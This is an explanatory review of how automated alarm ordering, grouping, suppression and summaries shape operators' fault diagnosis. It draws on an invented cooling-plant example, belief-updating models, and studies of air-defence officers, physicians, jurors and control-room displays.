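# How automated alert ordering, grouping and summaries affect human fault diagnosis

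## How does an alert system come between a fault and the operator?

An alert is any automated signal that something needs attention. People in refineries and nuclear power stations usually call it an alarm. Pilots, plant operators, intensive care nurses and network engineers all depend on alerts because their equipment mostly runs itself and nobody can watch every part of it. When something breaks, they usually learn of it from a screen rather than by seeing the broken part. Software has already ordered and grouped the alerts on that screen, hidden a few, and perhaps condensed the rest into a sentence or a suggested cause. Those choices can save a crew several minutes, but they can also contribute to misdiagnosis, in which a trained person settles on the wrong fault although evidence for the right one was available.

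An operator who monitors an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong is doing what researchers call a supervisory task. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a 1984 workshop report by Sheridan and Hennessy, describes this work as starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, because the usual approach leaves that person responsible for abnormal conditions.

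### From the sensor to the screen

In a small invented plant, a pump pushes cooling water around a loop. One power supply feeds both the pump and sensor B, one of the loop's two temperature sensors. At 14:02:10 the supply fails. Sensor B goes dead at once, the pump stops a second later, and the flow drops below its limit within another five seconds. A minute and a half after the failure, sensor A, which has its own supply, detects that the water is too hot. The operator receives four alarms. None of them is for the failed power supply, which has no alarm.

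Each alarm began when the system compared a reading with a threshold, which engineers call a setpoint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 report on nuclear control rooms, *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, treats the alarm system and the operator as two monitors in a row, each with its own standard for how much evidence of a fault is enough. A setpoint close to the normal value gives early warning but produces false alarms whenever the reading drifts, and operators who have seen many false alarms lose confidence in the system and wait for more proof. In the invented plant, a lower temperature limit would have triggered the last alarm perhaps a minute earlier, but it would also have caused false alarms on hot afternoons.

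Software then checks whether the signal is genuine, a step called signal validation. It compares sensors that measure the same or related things and discards readings from broken instruments. It is right to reject sensor B's reading, but sensor B's failure is evidence about the power supply, and the operator loses that evidence if the system discards the reading without raising an alarm.

Other rules remove alarms that are not relevant. A designer may hide a low-pressure alarm during start-up, when low pressure is normal, or drop the "high" alarm once the "very high" alarm is on. One rule in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list shows the cause and hides its effect, so the operator sees "pump trip" (the pump has shut down) but not the "low flow" that follows. In the invented plant, this rule removes an alarm the operator can do without, but the remaining alarm still points to the pump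 and not to the fault in the power supply. The rule treats the pump as the cause only because nobody wrote a rule about the power supply, and an operator who takes the pump trip for the original fault will look no further.

Systems differ in what they do with hidden alarms, and writers differ in what they call it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report uses "filtering" for alarms that operators can no longer reach and "suppression" for alarms they can call up on request, but notes that other writers use the terms interchangeably. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, uses "filtering" for the logical rules themselves. In its broad sense, suppression means keeping alarms off the main display because someone has judged them redundant or unimportant, whether or not the operator can retrieve them.

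Some processing changes the order of alarms as a side effect. Stanton and colleagues describe a short time lag that stops a reading from setting off an alarm every time it wobbles across its limit. If the designer gave sensor B's alarm a ten-second lag, it would reach the screen third, after the alarms for the stopped pump and the low flow, even though the sensor failed first. Even a list sorted by time can therefore show the order in which the software released the alarms, which may differ from the order of events.

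Computer networks use much the same methods under other names. Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, the documentation for a tool that passes alerts from monitoring software to engineers, gives the example of a network partition, a break that cuts one part of a network off from another. Half the running copies of a service lose contact with their database, and each sets off its own alert. The tool can group these hundreds of alerts by cluster and alert name, so that the engineer on duty gets a single message and can still look up which copies are affected. The engineer has to infer the partition, because the message only reports lost contact with a database. The tool can also mute alerts while a related one is active ("inhibition") or for a set period ("silences"), and it can be set to drop new alerts once too many share a name.

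### The same four alarms, shown four ways

Here is what the operator of the invented plant might see under four common designs.

| Display | On the screen | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| List by time | 14:02:10 sensor B faulty; 14:02:11 pump stopped; 14:02:16 low flow; 14:03:40 high temperature | Which alarm is most urgent; which items share a power supply |
| List by priority | High temperature; low flow; pump stopped; sensor B faulty | The sequence, which here runs exactly the other way |
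| Group by equipment | Cooling loop: pump stopped, low flow, high temperature. Instruments: sensor B faulty | Any link between the two groups |
| One-sentence summary | "The cooling pump has stopped, causing low flow and high temperature." | The sensor alarm, the times, and any hint that the pump may have lost power |

Everything in the summary is true, but it suggests a broken pump because the person or program that wrote it left out the one alarm that does not fit that diagnosis.

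Suppose that when the pump stops, the operator thinks a motor fault is ten times as likely as a dead power supply. The low-flow alarm doesn't change those odds, because flow drops whatever stopped the pump. A dead supply would almost certainly trigger the sensor alarm too, but with a motor fault that alarm would appear only by coincidence, say one time in a thousand. The sensor alarm therefore raises the odds of a dead supply from 1:10 to about 100:1. The plant and the figures are invented, but in real plants too, the alarm that best separates two explanations can be the least urgent on the screen. The operator must also know that the sensor and the pump share a supply, which none of the four displays shows.

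The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that alerts give pilots the information to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do. Its *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and respond. A warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response, while a caution leaves the response for later. Ranking by urgency is sensible for keeping an aircraft in the air, but it doesn't show which condition caused which. A pilot who reads the top alert as the root of the problem is using the ranking for something its designers did not intend.

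Professional operators have noticed such gaps in realistic displays. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report, six two-person crews handled simulated disturbances using several display designs. They liked alarm tiles, which are labelled windows that light up in a fixed place, but missed having the times, sequence, setpoints and actual readings. Many said they needed the sequence to understand what had started an event. Message lists showed the sequence, but crews found them slow to read and stopped using them when alarms piled up. Alarms drawn into a diagram of the plant were easier to connect with their equipment, though some were out of sight on lower-level screens. The crews' measured performance differed much less between designs than their opinions did.

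Stanton and colleagues point out that a scrolling list keeps recent alarms in order but doesn't show where they are in the plant, and that the earliest ones may leave the screen as the list grows. In an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than one operator can read and answer them, the alarms closest to the original fault may be the first to go. They give a rate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major nuclear incident, but the figure comes from a personal communication, so it is only a rough guide. They also cite, at second hand, a 1972 study by Duncan in which seven alarms came up at once and the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four, and often used one. If that is typical, it matters a good deal which alarm the software puts where the operator looks first.

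### Noticing a fault and naming it

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, while diagnosis means deciding which fault explains the signs. In the invented plant, any one of the four alarms is enough for detection, but the operator may still need several minutes to diagnose the fault.

Two operators on that shift might respond differently. One acknowledges the high-temperature alarm within five seconds, presses the pump's start button, gets no response and calls a mechanic to look at the motor. The other spends forty seconds reading down to the sensor alarm and considering what the sensor and the pump have in common, then calls an electrician. If an experiment measured performance by the time to first response, the first operator would score higher despite making the wrong diagnosis.

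Operators can acknowledge an alarm without knowing what caused it. Stanton and colleagues cite Zwaga and Veldkamp's observation that operators tend to acknowledge alarms that flicker on and off before finding out where they come from. Removing alarms can also speed up responses, but it may remove evidence about the fault. Stanton and colleagues therefore list detection rate, time to diagnosis and quality of diagnosis as separate tests of any scheme for reducing alarms. Their own experiment tested only detection. Forty-five volunteers sorted power plant messages into targets and non-targets, and did worse when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. The volunteers did not have to explain a fault, so the result is not evidence that slower alarms improve diagnosis.

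Some evidence suggests that crews can detect events faster without diagnosing them better. In a 1985 simulator study by Baker and colleagues, reviewed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report, crews detected events faster with text displays but showed no significant difference in diagnosis. This evidence is weak. Only seven crews took part, so the study could have missed a real difference. The experimenters also varied display type and alarm filtering together, so nobody can say which of them produced the faster detection.

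Speed still matters, because a crew that restores the flow of cooling water by any means gains time, even if it is wrong about the cause. But a fast response does not show that the crew has identified the cause correctly.

### Errors that start with the display

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In the invented plant, the power supply has no alarm, so the operator never checks it. Automation bias can also lead to a commission error, in which the operator acts on a wrong automated message or recommendation. For example, the screen suggests "pump motor failed" and the operator sends for a mechanic without reading the available sensor alarm. A wrong outcome alone does not establish bias, because an operator who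 looked at all four alarms and still decided on the motor misjudged the evidence rather than failing to look at it.

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail. The pump and sensor B, for example, look unrelated on a drawing of the water loop, and only the wiring diagram shows their connection.

Dependent alerts stem from the same fault or the same sensor, so they do not count as separate evidence. An operator who treats low flow and high temperature as two further confirmations of a broken pump has counted one observation three times. The same power failure also triggers the sensor alarm, but by a path that does not run through the pump, so the operator can use that alarm to tell a dead supply from a bad motor. In the network example, the three-hundredth alert adds almost no evidence of a partition, but it helps the engineer see how far the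 damage extends.

### How much of the diagnosis the software does

Sorting alerts and suggesting a cause are both forms of automation, but they leave the operator with very different amounts of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. At each stage, the machine may do anything from none of the work to all of it. They also warn that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them.

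Sensors, setpoints and a plain list by time belong to gathering. Priority order and grouping lie near the boundary with analysis, because a designer has decided in advance what is urgent and what belongs together, and the operator sees the result without the reasoning. Cause-and-effect suppression and written summaries are well within analysis. A suggested cause is as far as analysis can go, since it is a diagnosis, and the operator is left only to accept or reject it. An on-screen recommendation such as "start the standby pump" belongs to choosing, and starting the pump automatically belongs to acting.

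The four stages may not be a reliable guide to whether misdiagnosis increases as the software does more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fit poorly with observations from real settings. The stages are useful for identifying which part of the work a display has taken over, but only studies of operators can show whether they then do that part better or worse.

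## Does the order in which alerts appear change the diagnosis?

In the invented cooling plant, the list by time and the list by priority contain the same four alarms in opposite orders. The alarm for the faulty sensor comes first on the time list and last on the priority list, below three alarms that all fit a broken pump. An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the sequence of the evidence. It would occur here if an operator blamed the power supply after reading one list and the pump motor after reading the other. Primacy means giving too much weight to early items, and recency means giving too much to late ones.

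### Why order should make no difference

The two lists should lead to the same diagnosis under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The operator starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each alarm, which is how much more probable that alarm is under one explanation than under the other. The sensor alarm, which raised the odds of a dead power supply from 1:10 to about 100:1, multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever it appears in the list, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

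Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, illustrates the requirement with a manager who has two new employees with identical references. Each does one task well and one badly, but in opposite orders. After both tasks, the manager should think equally well of them.

With alarms, the order of events is itself evidence about the fault. If a sensor fails a second before a pump stops, something upstream of both has probably failed. If the pump stops first, its motor may have seized, drawn too much current and tripped the breaker that also feeds the sensor. An operator who reaches different diagnoses in these two cases is reasoning well. A difference in diagnosis is an order effect only if the events and their times are the same and the alarms are presented in a different order. If a priority list omits the times and the operator misdiagnoses the fault, the missing times may be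 the cause, rather than the order of the list.

Bayes' rule also assumes that a person starts with one definite set of probabilities. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), a theoretical paper, considers someone who is unsure which starting probabilities to trust, so works with several sets and applies the rule only to some of them as evidence arrives. The first piece of evidence affects which sets remain when the next arrives, which produces primacy but never recency. A crew that rules out the power supply when the pump stops would be in much the same position, because it would no longer be considering the right explanation when the sensor alarm appears.

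### The belief-adjustment model

Most experiments on the subject test the model in Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 paper, *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues summarise it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people anchor on their current belief, then adjust it according to how strongly each new piece of information confirms or contradicts it.

After contrary evidence: new belief = S + aSs

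After supporting evidence: new belief = S + b(1 − S)s

S is the person's current belief in an explanation, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the new evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The person's sensitivity to contrary evidence is a, and their sensitivity to supporting evidence is b. At 0, the person ignores that kind of evidence. Contrary evidence removes a share of the current belief, while supporting evidence adds a share of the gap between that belief and certainty.

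Suppose an operator gives a motor fault an even chance, so S = 0.5, and a and b are both 1. One item supports the motor fault with strength +0.5 and another opposes it with strength −0.5. If the supporting item comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the opposing item then lowers it to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the opposing item comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The last column below shows the results from Bayes' rule if the two items have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, which produce the same first step.

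| Order | Start | After the first item | After both, in the model | After both, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, then contrary | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Contrary, then support | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The operator ends up favoring the diagnosis that the last item supported, which is a recency effect. This happens because the same contrary item lowers belief more when belief is high, a prediction that Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues single out. For example, an item that lowers a belief of 0.75 by 0.375 lowers a belief of 0.5 by only 0.25.

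If the supporting item has strength p and the contrary item has strength −q, the formulas predict that the two orders will produce final beliefs exactly abpq apart, whatever the initial belief. When a and b are both 1, two items of strength 0.5 give a gap of 0.25, while two of strength 0.1 give a gap of only 0.01. If all the evidence points the same way, the formulas give the same answer in any order. The gap also disappears when a is 0, but then the person is ignoring contrary evidence, which is a worse fault than recency.

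*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this part of the model and largely confirmed it. When items conflicted, participants gave more weight to the later ones, and this recency effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not eliminate the effect. This suggests that when someone already suspects the motor, the position of the one alarm that contradicts that diagnosis should matter, while the order of alarms that fit it, such as low flow, high temperature and a stopped pump, should hardly matter.

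The formulas above are the model's "adding" version, which suits questions such as "has the motor failed?". *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains that Hogarth and Einhorn also had an "averaging" version for estimates, such as how hot the water is. In this version, the person compares each new item with their current belief, so mildly supportive evidence can lower a strong belief because the evidence is weaker than that belief.

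In the step-by-step form described so far, a person revises the belief after each item. In the end-of-sequence form, the person waits, combines the evidence and adjusts once. If the operator combined both items before moving from 0.5, the items would cancel and their order would not matter. For short, simple tasks, however, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy in this form. This could happen if the early items set the starting position and the single adjustment is too small, so the first impression keeps too much influence. For complex tasks, they expected recency even when people give only one judgement at the end, because holding many items in memory is hard and people revise item by item instead.

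### Air-defence officers

Adelman and Bresnick (1992) studied this question with professionals in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*. Operators of Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, have to decide from what they see on a screen whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and whether to engage it. A 1995 report by the same pair, *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, describes an experiment on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in different sequences identified the aircraft differently and took different engagement actions.

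The direction of the effect is less certain. In a 1993 test, Adelman's group found that air-defence officers gave more weight to later information (recency), as the model predicts. But in a 1996 test, the group found more weight given to earlier information (primacy), which contradicts the model.

Adelman explains the order effect by suggesting that experienced people reinterpret evidence in light of what they have already seen. In a seminar talk on the Patriot work, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, he proposed that the result depends on whether officers can explain away the latest information. Those who can keep their first impression, which produces primacy, while those who can't have to take the new information seriously, which produces recency. He said that the research supported this for individuals and for two-person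 teams, so adding a second person apparently did not remove the effect.

The model depends on the assumption that an item's strength, judged independently, stays the same whatever came before it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* calls this strength s. If officers reinterpret an item according to its place in the sequence, s changes with the order, and the formulas can't predict anything until somebody measures s again. In the cooling plant, an operator who has settled on a motor fault may remember that a technician was working near sensor B that morning, and so give the sensor's alarm no weight. Without the technician, the same alarm in the same position might overturn the diagnosis.

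The account is plausible, but it can be made to fit any result after the fact, because one can read primacy as a sign that the officers explained the evidence away and recency as a sign that they didn't. Researchers could test it fairly by asking other officers beforehand which items they could explain away, then using the answers to predict whether primacy or recency would occur.

If Adelman is right, control room operators may lean towards primacy, because they can nearly always explain away an alarm that contradicts their diagnosis. Stanton and colleagues cite Hale and Glendon's proposal that once an alarm has proved false, an operator's first hypothesis the next time it sounds is that it is false again. The more nuisance alarms a plant produces, the easier it becomes to dismiss one that contradicts the current diagnosis. The Patriot experiments did not test this directly.

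Research on a decision aid for US Navy ships found a similar tendency. Some commanding officers and tactical action officers, who direct a ship's response to approaching aircraft, kept their initial threat assessment for a whole scenario regardless of new information. This resembles primacy, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that presents the same information in two different orders, because the officers may have had good reasons to keep their first assessment.

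Some researchers reply that such experts are not making an error, because an experienced officer recognises a pattern rather than adding up separate items, and a pattern can include sequence. The plant example partly supports this, since "sensor, then pump" and "pump, then sensor" are different patterns with different likely causes. But the argument holds only when the order on the screen follows the order of events. If a time lag in the software or a sorting rule produced the order, the pattern an operator sees in it reflects the software rather than the fault. Experts may well reach their judgements by matching patterns, but those judgements can still be wrong.

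The experiment in Adelman and Bresnick's 1995 report established the bias but did not test a remedy. They hoped a better display might help, and proposed to investigate whether modifying it would remove the bias. How much a display could help depends on why the bias occurs. Keeping early information in view should help an officer who has lost track of it, but it would do much less for one who remembers every item and has explained one of them away.

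### Physicians

The pattern-matching defence is harder to apply to medical experiments, because the position of an old illness in a questionnaire has no bearing on when the patient had it. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) asked family physicians to read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological disturbance that had passed, and a normal brain scan. The physicians then estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. They rated a transient ischaemic attack less likely when the cancer history came at the end than at the beginning. Both less and more experienced physicians showed this recency effect.

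Some of the physicians gave a probability after each piece of information and others gave one judgement at the end, and both groups showed recency. Chapman and colleagues concluded that this contradicts the belief-adjustment model, which they read as predicting primacy for the single judgement. Hogarth and Einhorn did expect recency in complex tasks with either response format, but they counted a task as complex only if it involved a lot of information or unfamiliar material. For a family physician, a short case about a cancer patient involves neither.

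An earlier experiment, *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1995), also varied when physicians read the past medical history. One group of family physicians read it before everything else, and another read the same history after the present illness, physical examination and laboratory results. Those who read it first considered it much less significant, and the two groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis. In both groups, the main source of error was the physicians' estimate of the disease's initial probability. They were better at judging the accuracy of tests and revising their opinions after results. If operators are like these physicians, a poor sense of how often power supplies fail could mislead them as much as a badly ordered list.

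*Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers sent a written case about a young woman with painful urination to 400 randomly selected family physicians, randomly assigning them to receive the details in one of two orders, and got 315 usable replies. After reading only the main complaint, the two groups put the probability of a urinary tract infection at 67.4% and 67.8%. By the end, physicians who had read the history and physical examination first put it at 50.9%, while those who had read them last put it at 59.1%. Bergus and colleagues also calculated that physicians gave the history and physical examination more weight when they read them last.

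This is good evidence that the effect exists among professionals doing familiar work, because the design was randomised, the sample was large for this field and the starting estimates matched. But a gap of about eight points is modest. It could change a close decision about treatment, but not the decision of a physician who would treat at both 50% and 60%.

### Judging one at a time or all together

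An operator may revise the diagnosis at each alarm when alarms come in slowly, but may form a single judgement after returning to a full screen. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared these two ways of judging, though their participants were members of the public considering a criminal trial. They based the case loosely on that of Sally Clark, a British mother who was convicted of killing her two sons and later cleared. Each participant read four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence, one set after the other.

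In the first study, 81 people judged the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence, and 78 judged it only after each complete set. Among those who judged piece by piece, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last, and their verdicts also shifted with the order. Among those who judged whole sets, order made no significant difference to probabilities or verdicts. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The averages were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance. Qiao and Lagnado infer that recency effects occur only when people judge the latest evidence piece by piece.

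The model's end-of-sequence predictions don't fit these results well. Qiao and Lagnado's case counts as complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, so the model predicts recency even for people who judge whole sets of evidence, but they showed none. For the physicians, the model predicted primacy in a simple case, but they showed recency. The model's step-by-step predictions were more accurate in both experiments.

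The study may have missed an order effect among the 78 people who judged the evidence in sets. Bergus and colleagues needed 315 physicians to detect a gap of eight points, and a sample of 78 could easily miss one of that size. Qiao and Lagnado's data do support the claim that order matters less when people judge the evidence in sets, because the difference between the two conditions was itself statistically significant.

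Judging everything together didn't make people more accurate in every respect. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each item or set of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of guilt that each person's answers implied. Those who judged piece by piece stayed close to their calculated figures at each stage. Those who judged whole sets and read the defence last put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their answers implied 63%.

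So the piece-by-piece group showed a large order effect even though, by their own estimates, they updated roughly correctly. The most likely explanation is that order changed how strong each item seemed to them, which is close to what Adelman proposed for the Patriot officers. Another possibility is that answering so many questions about likelihood made people unusually careful to be consistent.

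To explain how some people judge the evidence as a whole, Qiao and Lagnado favour Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's argument that jurors build a story connecting the evidence. Someone fitting events into a story has less reason to care which appeared first, but may forget or play down one that doesn't fit. In the cooling plant, "the pump broke, so the flow fell and the water heated up" is a coherent story with no place for the sensor alarm, so an operator could choose the wrong fault even if the order of the alerts had no effect.

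Pennington and Hastie also found that the arrangement of evidence mattered when it made a story easier or harder to build. Jurors decided differently when the evidence followed the order of events than when it was organised by legal issue. On an alarm screen, the nearest equivalents are listing alarms by time and grouping them by equipment or priority. Control-room researchers have tested this design choice more directly.

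### How many people show the effect

The average gap of eight points among Bergus's physicians could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that a third of them moved by about 25 and the rest not at all. Sarnoff's experiment can distinguish between these possibilities because each participant saw the same evidence in several orders. In an abstract task, participants used four signals to guess which of two states was the true one, reporting a probability after each signal. Each signal was right 60% of the time in one version of the task and 80% in another. In the most important sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted, and Sarnoff varied when the conflicting one arrived.

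Participants saw three signals supporting one state and one supporting the other, and only a quarter to a third of them showed order dependence. For most of the others, the position of the conflicting signal made almost no difference. The order-dependent minority reported beliefs in the majority's side that were between 25.3 and 56.9 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. When it came earlier, its exact position hardly mattered. Many of this group ended up favouring the state that only the last signal supported. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives the other state a probability of about 69% when signals are 60% reliable and about 94% when they are 80% reliable.

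The same people tended to do this from one sequence to the next, so it looks like a habit. In a control room, that is a different problem from a small bias that everyone shares. One person in a crew of three might change their diagnosis with each new alarm while the other two hold steady, and a test that averages over crews would show only a mild effect. However, Sarnoff's signals were simple and had no technical meaning, so the split may be different among professionals who can think of explanations for each alarm.

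*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome. Sarnoff describes work by Kieren and colleagues in which people overreacted to a signal that broke a streak, then returned roughly to their original belief after the next signal. An operator who did that would be most likely to act on the wrong diagnosis between the alarm that broke the streak and the next one. Sarnoff also notes that the wider literature is mixed, with some studies finding recency effects and others finding that people tend to favour their existing beliefs.

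Nearly everyone in Sarnoff's experiment departed from Bayes' rule in another way. The same new signal left participants with more extreme beliefs when they had reached their current probability signal by signal than when they had been given that probability as a starting point. Among those who showed no order effect, the gap reached 15 percentage points in some conditions. If operators behave similarly, someone who has watched the alarms arrive may be surer of the diagnosis than a colleague who is told the current best guess at a shift handover, even though both have the same grounds for it.

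### From a sequence to a list on a screen

In experiments, people who see all the evidence at once tend to weigh the items and add them up, while people who see it piece by piece tend to adjust their judgement after each item. Operators can use an alarm list either way. The list stays on the screen, so they can go back to an early item, unlike someone who has only heard the evidence. But they still have to read the list in some order, and Chapman's physicians gave more weight to later information even when they made a single judgement after reading the whole case. The experiments on order are therefore a better guide to a fault that develops over several minutes than to one that fills the screen with alarms in a few seconds.

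In that second situation, position may matter mainly because operators don't read everything. Duncan's skilled operator, for example, seemed to use at most four of seven simultaneous alarms. According to Stanton and colleagues, that operator's skill apparently lay in rules of thumb: narrow the possibilities to a small set, follow the most probable path and check selected readings. This is efficient when the fault is common. But Duncan's observation doesn't compare different orders, so it can't show that operators pay the most attention to the top of the list.

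Still, it suggests that display order could change a diagnosis even when people update without bias. One operator in the cooling plant might read only the top three alarms on the priority list (high temperature, low flow and pump stopped). By the figures given earlier, a motor fault is still ten times as likely as a failed power supply, given those alarms. Another operator might read only the top two on the time list (sensor B faulty and pump stopped) and get odds of 100:1 in favor of a failed power supply. Both would have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the alarms they read. The same thing could happen when software ranks candidate faults and the operator stops at the first plausible one.

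The right remedy depends on whether the operator read the key alarm. If the operator read it but gave it too little weight, moving it up the screen may not help, and could make matters worse if the operator gives more weight to whatever comes last (recency). If the operator never reached it, moving it up would help. Recency can also be useful. Suppose a software lag had delayed the sensor alarm until the operator already suspected the motor. An operator who overreacts to late, conflicting evidence would then have been more likely to think of the power supply than one who holds on to a first impression.

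## Does sorting, grouping or hiding alarms help operators find the fault?

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, about one every 2.3 seconds. Nobody can read alarms that quickly and also work out how they are connected.

The operators' control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave it, so they overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The operators had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

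Sorting the alarms could not have corrected the valve reading. To find the fault, someone had to notice that a vessel was filling although its outlet appeared to be open, and that required an overview of the whole process and time to think. The Health and Safety Executive says that one cause was that the screens gave no overview of the process, and that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. This is a judgement about a single accident, so it can't show how much a better display would have helped. To find that out, researchers have to give operators the same kinds of fault on different displays.

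### Lists, tiles and diagrams

Alarm displays differ in whether each alarm has a fixed position and whether its label stays visible when the alarm is inactive. A wall of tiles has both properties. A message list has neither, because a message appears only while its alarm is active and moves as others arrive. A process diagram gives each alarm a fixed position, for example by making a pump's symbol flash or change colour next to the pipes it serves, but the operator may have to open the right diagram to see it.

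When each alarm has a fixed tile, an operator who knows the panel can recognise an alarm by its position, without reading it, and a familiar fault by the pattern of lit tiles. Combs and Aghazadeh, cited by Stanton and colleagues, argue that lists mask alarms as they build up in a queue, and that showing alarms side by side could shorten response times and reduce training. But tiles don't prevent alarm floods. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms came on within minutes, in almost random locations. Advanced plants may also have many thousands of alarms, too many to give each one a tile.

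The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 report reviews several experiments that compared these formats. In one, Kragt (1984) had 24 trainees from chemical plants control a simulated process using lit windows, a copy of those windows on a screen, or a text list of alarms in sequence. The trainees did worse with the list, and the gap widened when there were more alarms. The suggested reason is that patterns are hard to recognise in a list. Kragt measured errors and how difficult the trainees found the task, so the result applies to process control in general rather than to diagnosis specifically.

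Fink and colleagues (1992) tested 15 licensed nuclear operators for the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry research body. The operators got information more quickly and easily from conventional tiles than from a screen, and did better when the alarms were grouped by system and function. The experiment simulated only the alarm system and measured how quickly and accurately operators could extract information from the display, so it did not test diagnosis.

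Some comparisons favoured tiles, but Reiersen and colleagues (1987) found no clear advantage for either a tile display or an advanced screen-based system in detecting abnormal events or locating the reading that had gone wrong. They concluded that no evidence supported building separate tile panels. Six of the ten participants were project staff, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence about professional crews. The researchers also didn't score diagnosis.

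The best format may change during a single fault. Operators in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment said that early in a disturbance they mainly needed to see which alarms were active and where in the plant they were, and that tiles showed this best. Later they needed the sequence and detail in the message list. Switching between the tiles and the list was sometimes difficult when many alarms were coming in.

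### Sorting by priority

Listing alarms by priority should help most when there are too many to handle, because it puts the urgent ones where the operator will reach them. Consistent with this, the Center for Operator Performance, an industry-backed research group, found that students did about 40% better with alarms grouped by priority at the higher of the alarm rates tested. A follow-up with professional operators found a smaller gain, perhaps because professionals already have their own ways of picking out urgent alarms and depend less on the list.

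These results show how well operators cope with alarms, not how well they diagnose faults. A priority list that helps an operator answer urgent alarms first can still put the most useful clue last, as it does with the sensor alarm in the cooling plant.

Splitting a list by priority also breaks up the sequence of alarms. Operators in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment said they didn't want many separate lists, such as one for each priority, because it would be hard to see the overall timing of the alarms. They liked the experiment's message lists, which kept alarms of different priorities together and showed first-priority alarms in red and second-priority ones in yellow. This design keeps the order of events, although the operator still has to pick out the red entries.

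### Grouping by equipment area

Grouping alarms by the part of the plant they come from gives the operator a smaller set that may share a cause. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) studied displays that do this, together with a strategy for using them, in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*. The same four researchers describe the trials in *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, published in Chemical Processing. A research consortium ran the trials in 2007 and 2008 with 45 working operators from four plants at Sasol's Secunda site in South Africa.

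The researchers compared a traditional list ordered by time with two new displays. Both new displays had a row of panels across the top, one for each major equipment area. In the first, each panel stacked its alarms with the newest at the top. In the second, the alarms ran from left to right, as on a trend chart, with the newest on the right, so the operator could see when trouble started in each area. Selecting a panel filtered the detailed list below to show only that area's alarms.

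Each operator had two hours of training and then faced six simulated floods of eight to ten minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, and the busiest had 316. Milford Haven's rate works out at about 257 per ten minutes, so the alarm rates in the harder scenarios were realistic. A flood contained only 30 distinct alarms on average, so a typical alarm came up between three and four times. A rule that merged repeats would have removed much of the load without hiding any fault.

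This experiment came closer to measuring diagnosis than the ones on tiles. The operators had to locate the problem in the plant, identify the key alarms and name the underlying condition the alarms pointed to, which is a diagnosis or close to it. But the researchers report only an overall alarm response score, which an operator could raise by locating more problems without explaining them any better. The operators also entered their answers in a form instead of running the plant, so they could not test an explanation by pressing a start button and watching what happened.

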